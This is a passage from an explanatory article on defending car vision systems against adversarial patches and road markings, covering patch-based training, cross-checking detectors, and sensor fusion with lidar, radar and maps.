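A developer can also train a model on marked pictures without offering a guarantee. *ARMOR* did this for a detector that looks for cars from above, using only 780 training pictures from a fixed camera. It put patches of random pixels on the cars and blacked out everything around them, so that the detector would learn to rely on the cars. It later added the original pictures, because a detector that had seen only black backgrounds reported cars where there were none.

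The team tested each stage against patches they had designed with knowledge of the trained detector. Random patches raised the detector's average confidence in the cars from 0.14 to 0.25. Adding black backgrounds raised it to 0.59, and the final mixture raised it to 0.62. The random patches could be made without an attack program, but they were not enough on their own.

The physical test used a printed patch made by an attacker who didn't know about the defence. The patch lowered an ordinarily trained detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.38, and the new detector's from 0.92 to 0.75. However, with motion blur and no patch, the new detector's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary one. Training on random pen lines might similarly help a classifier resist tags, but large printed squares are too different from thin lines for this test to show whether it would.

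### Comparing the camera with something else

A car can also check one vision program against another. For *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern from the ShapeShifter attack and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the pattern fooled the object detector, but a program that outlines objects pixel by pixel still found the sign, and the disagreement revealed the attack. The researchers had designed the pattern to fool only the object detector, so the test doesn't show whether the check would catch an attack on both programs.

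Defences that look for suspicious patterns can miss a marking that resembles an ordinary shadow or stain. According to the paper on chalk patterns, these defences look for statistical oddities such as fine noise, which such a marking lacks. Ma and colleagues tested several defences against their printed pictures of false signs, and most reduced the attack only partly, even at high strength. One that searches for suspicious regions seemed to help least, although the detector still found 97 per cent of ordinary signs with it switched on.

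Those researchers suggest checking the camera against radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A thin line of ink or chalk has almost no height, so neither sensor should mistake it for a kerb. But *TwinIR* (2026) cites attacks that fooled systems combining cameras and lidar by keeping the two sensors' readings consistent. Distance measurements also can't show which number is on a speed limit sign. To check the number, the car needs a map or a memory of earlier signs, and a map helps only if it is up to date and the car gives it priority over the camera. Where a temporary limit is new, the camera may be right and the map wrong.
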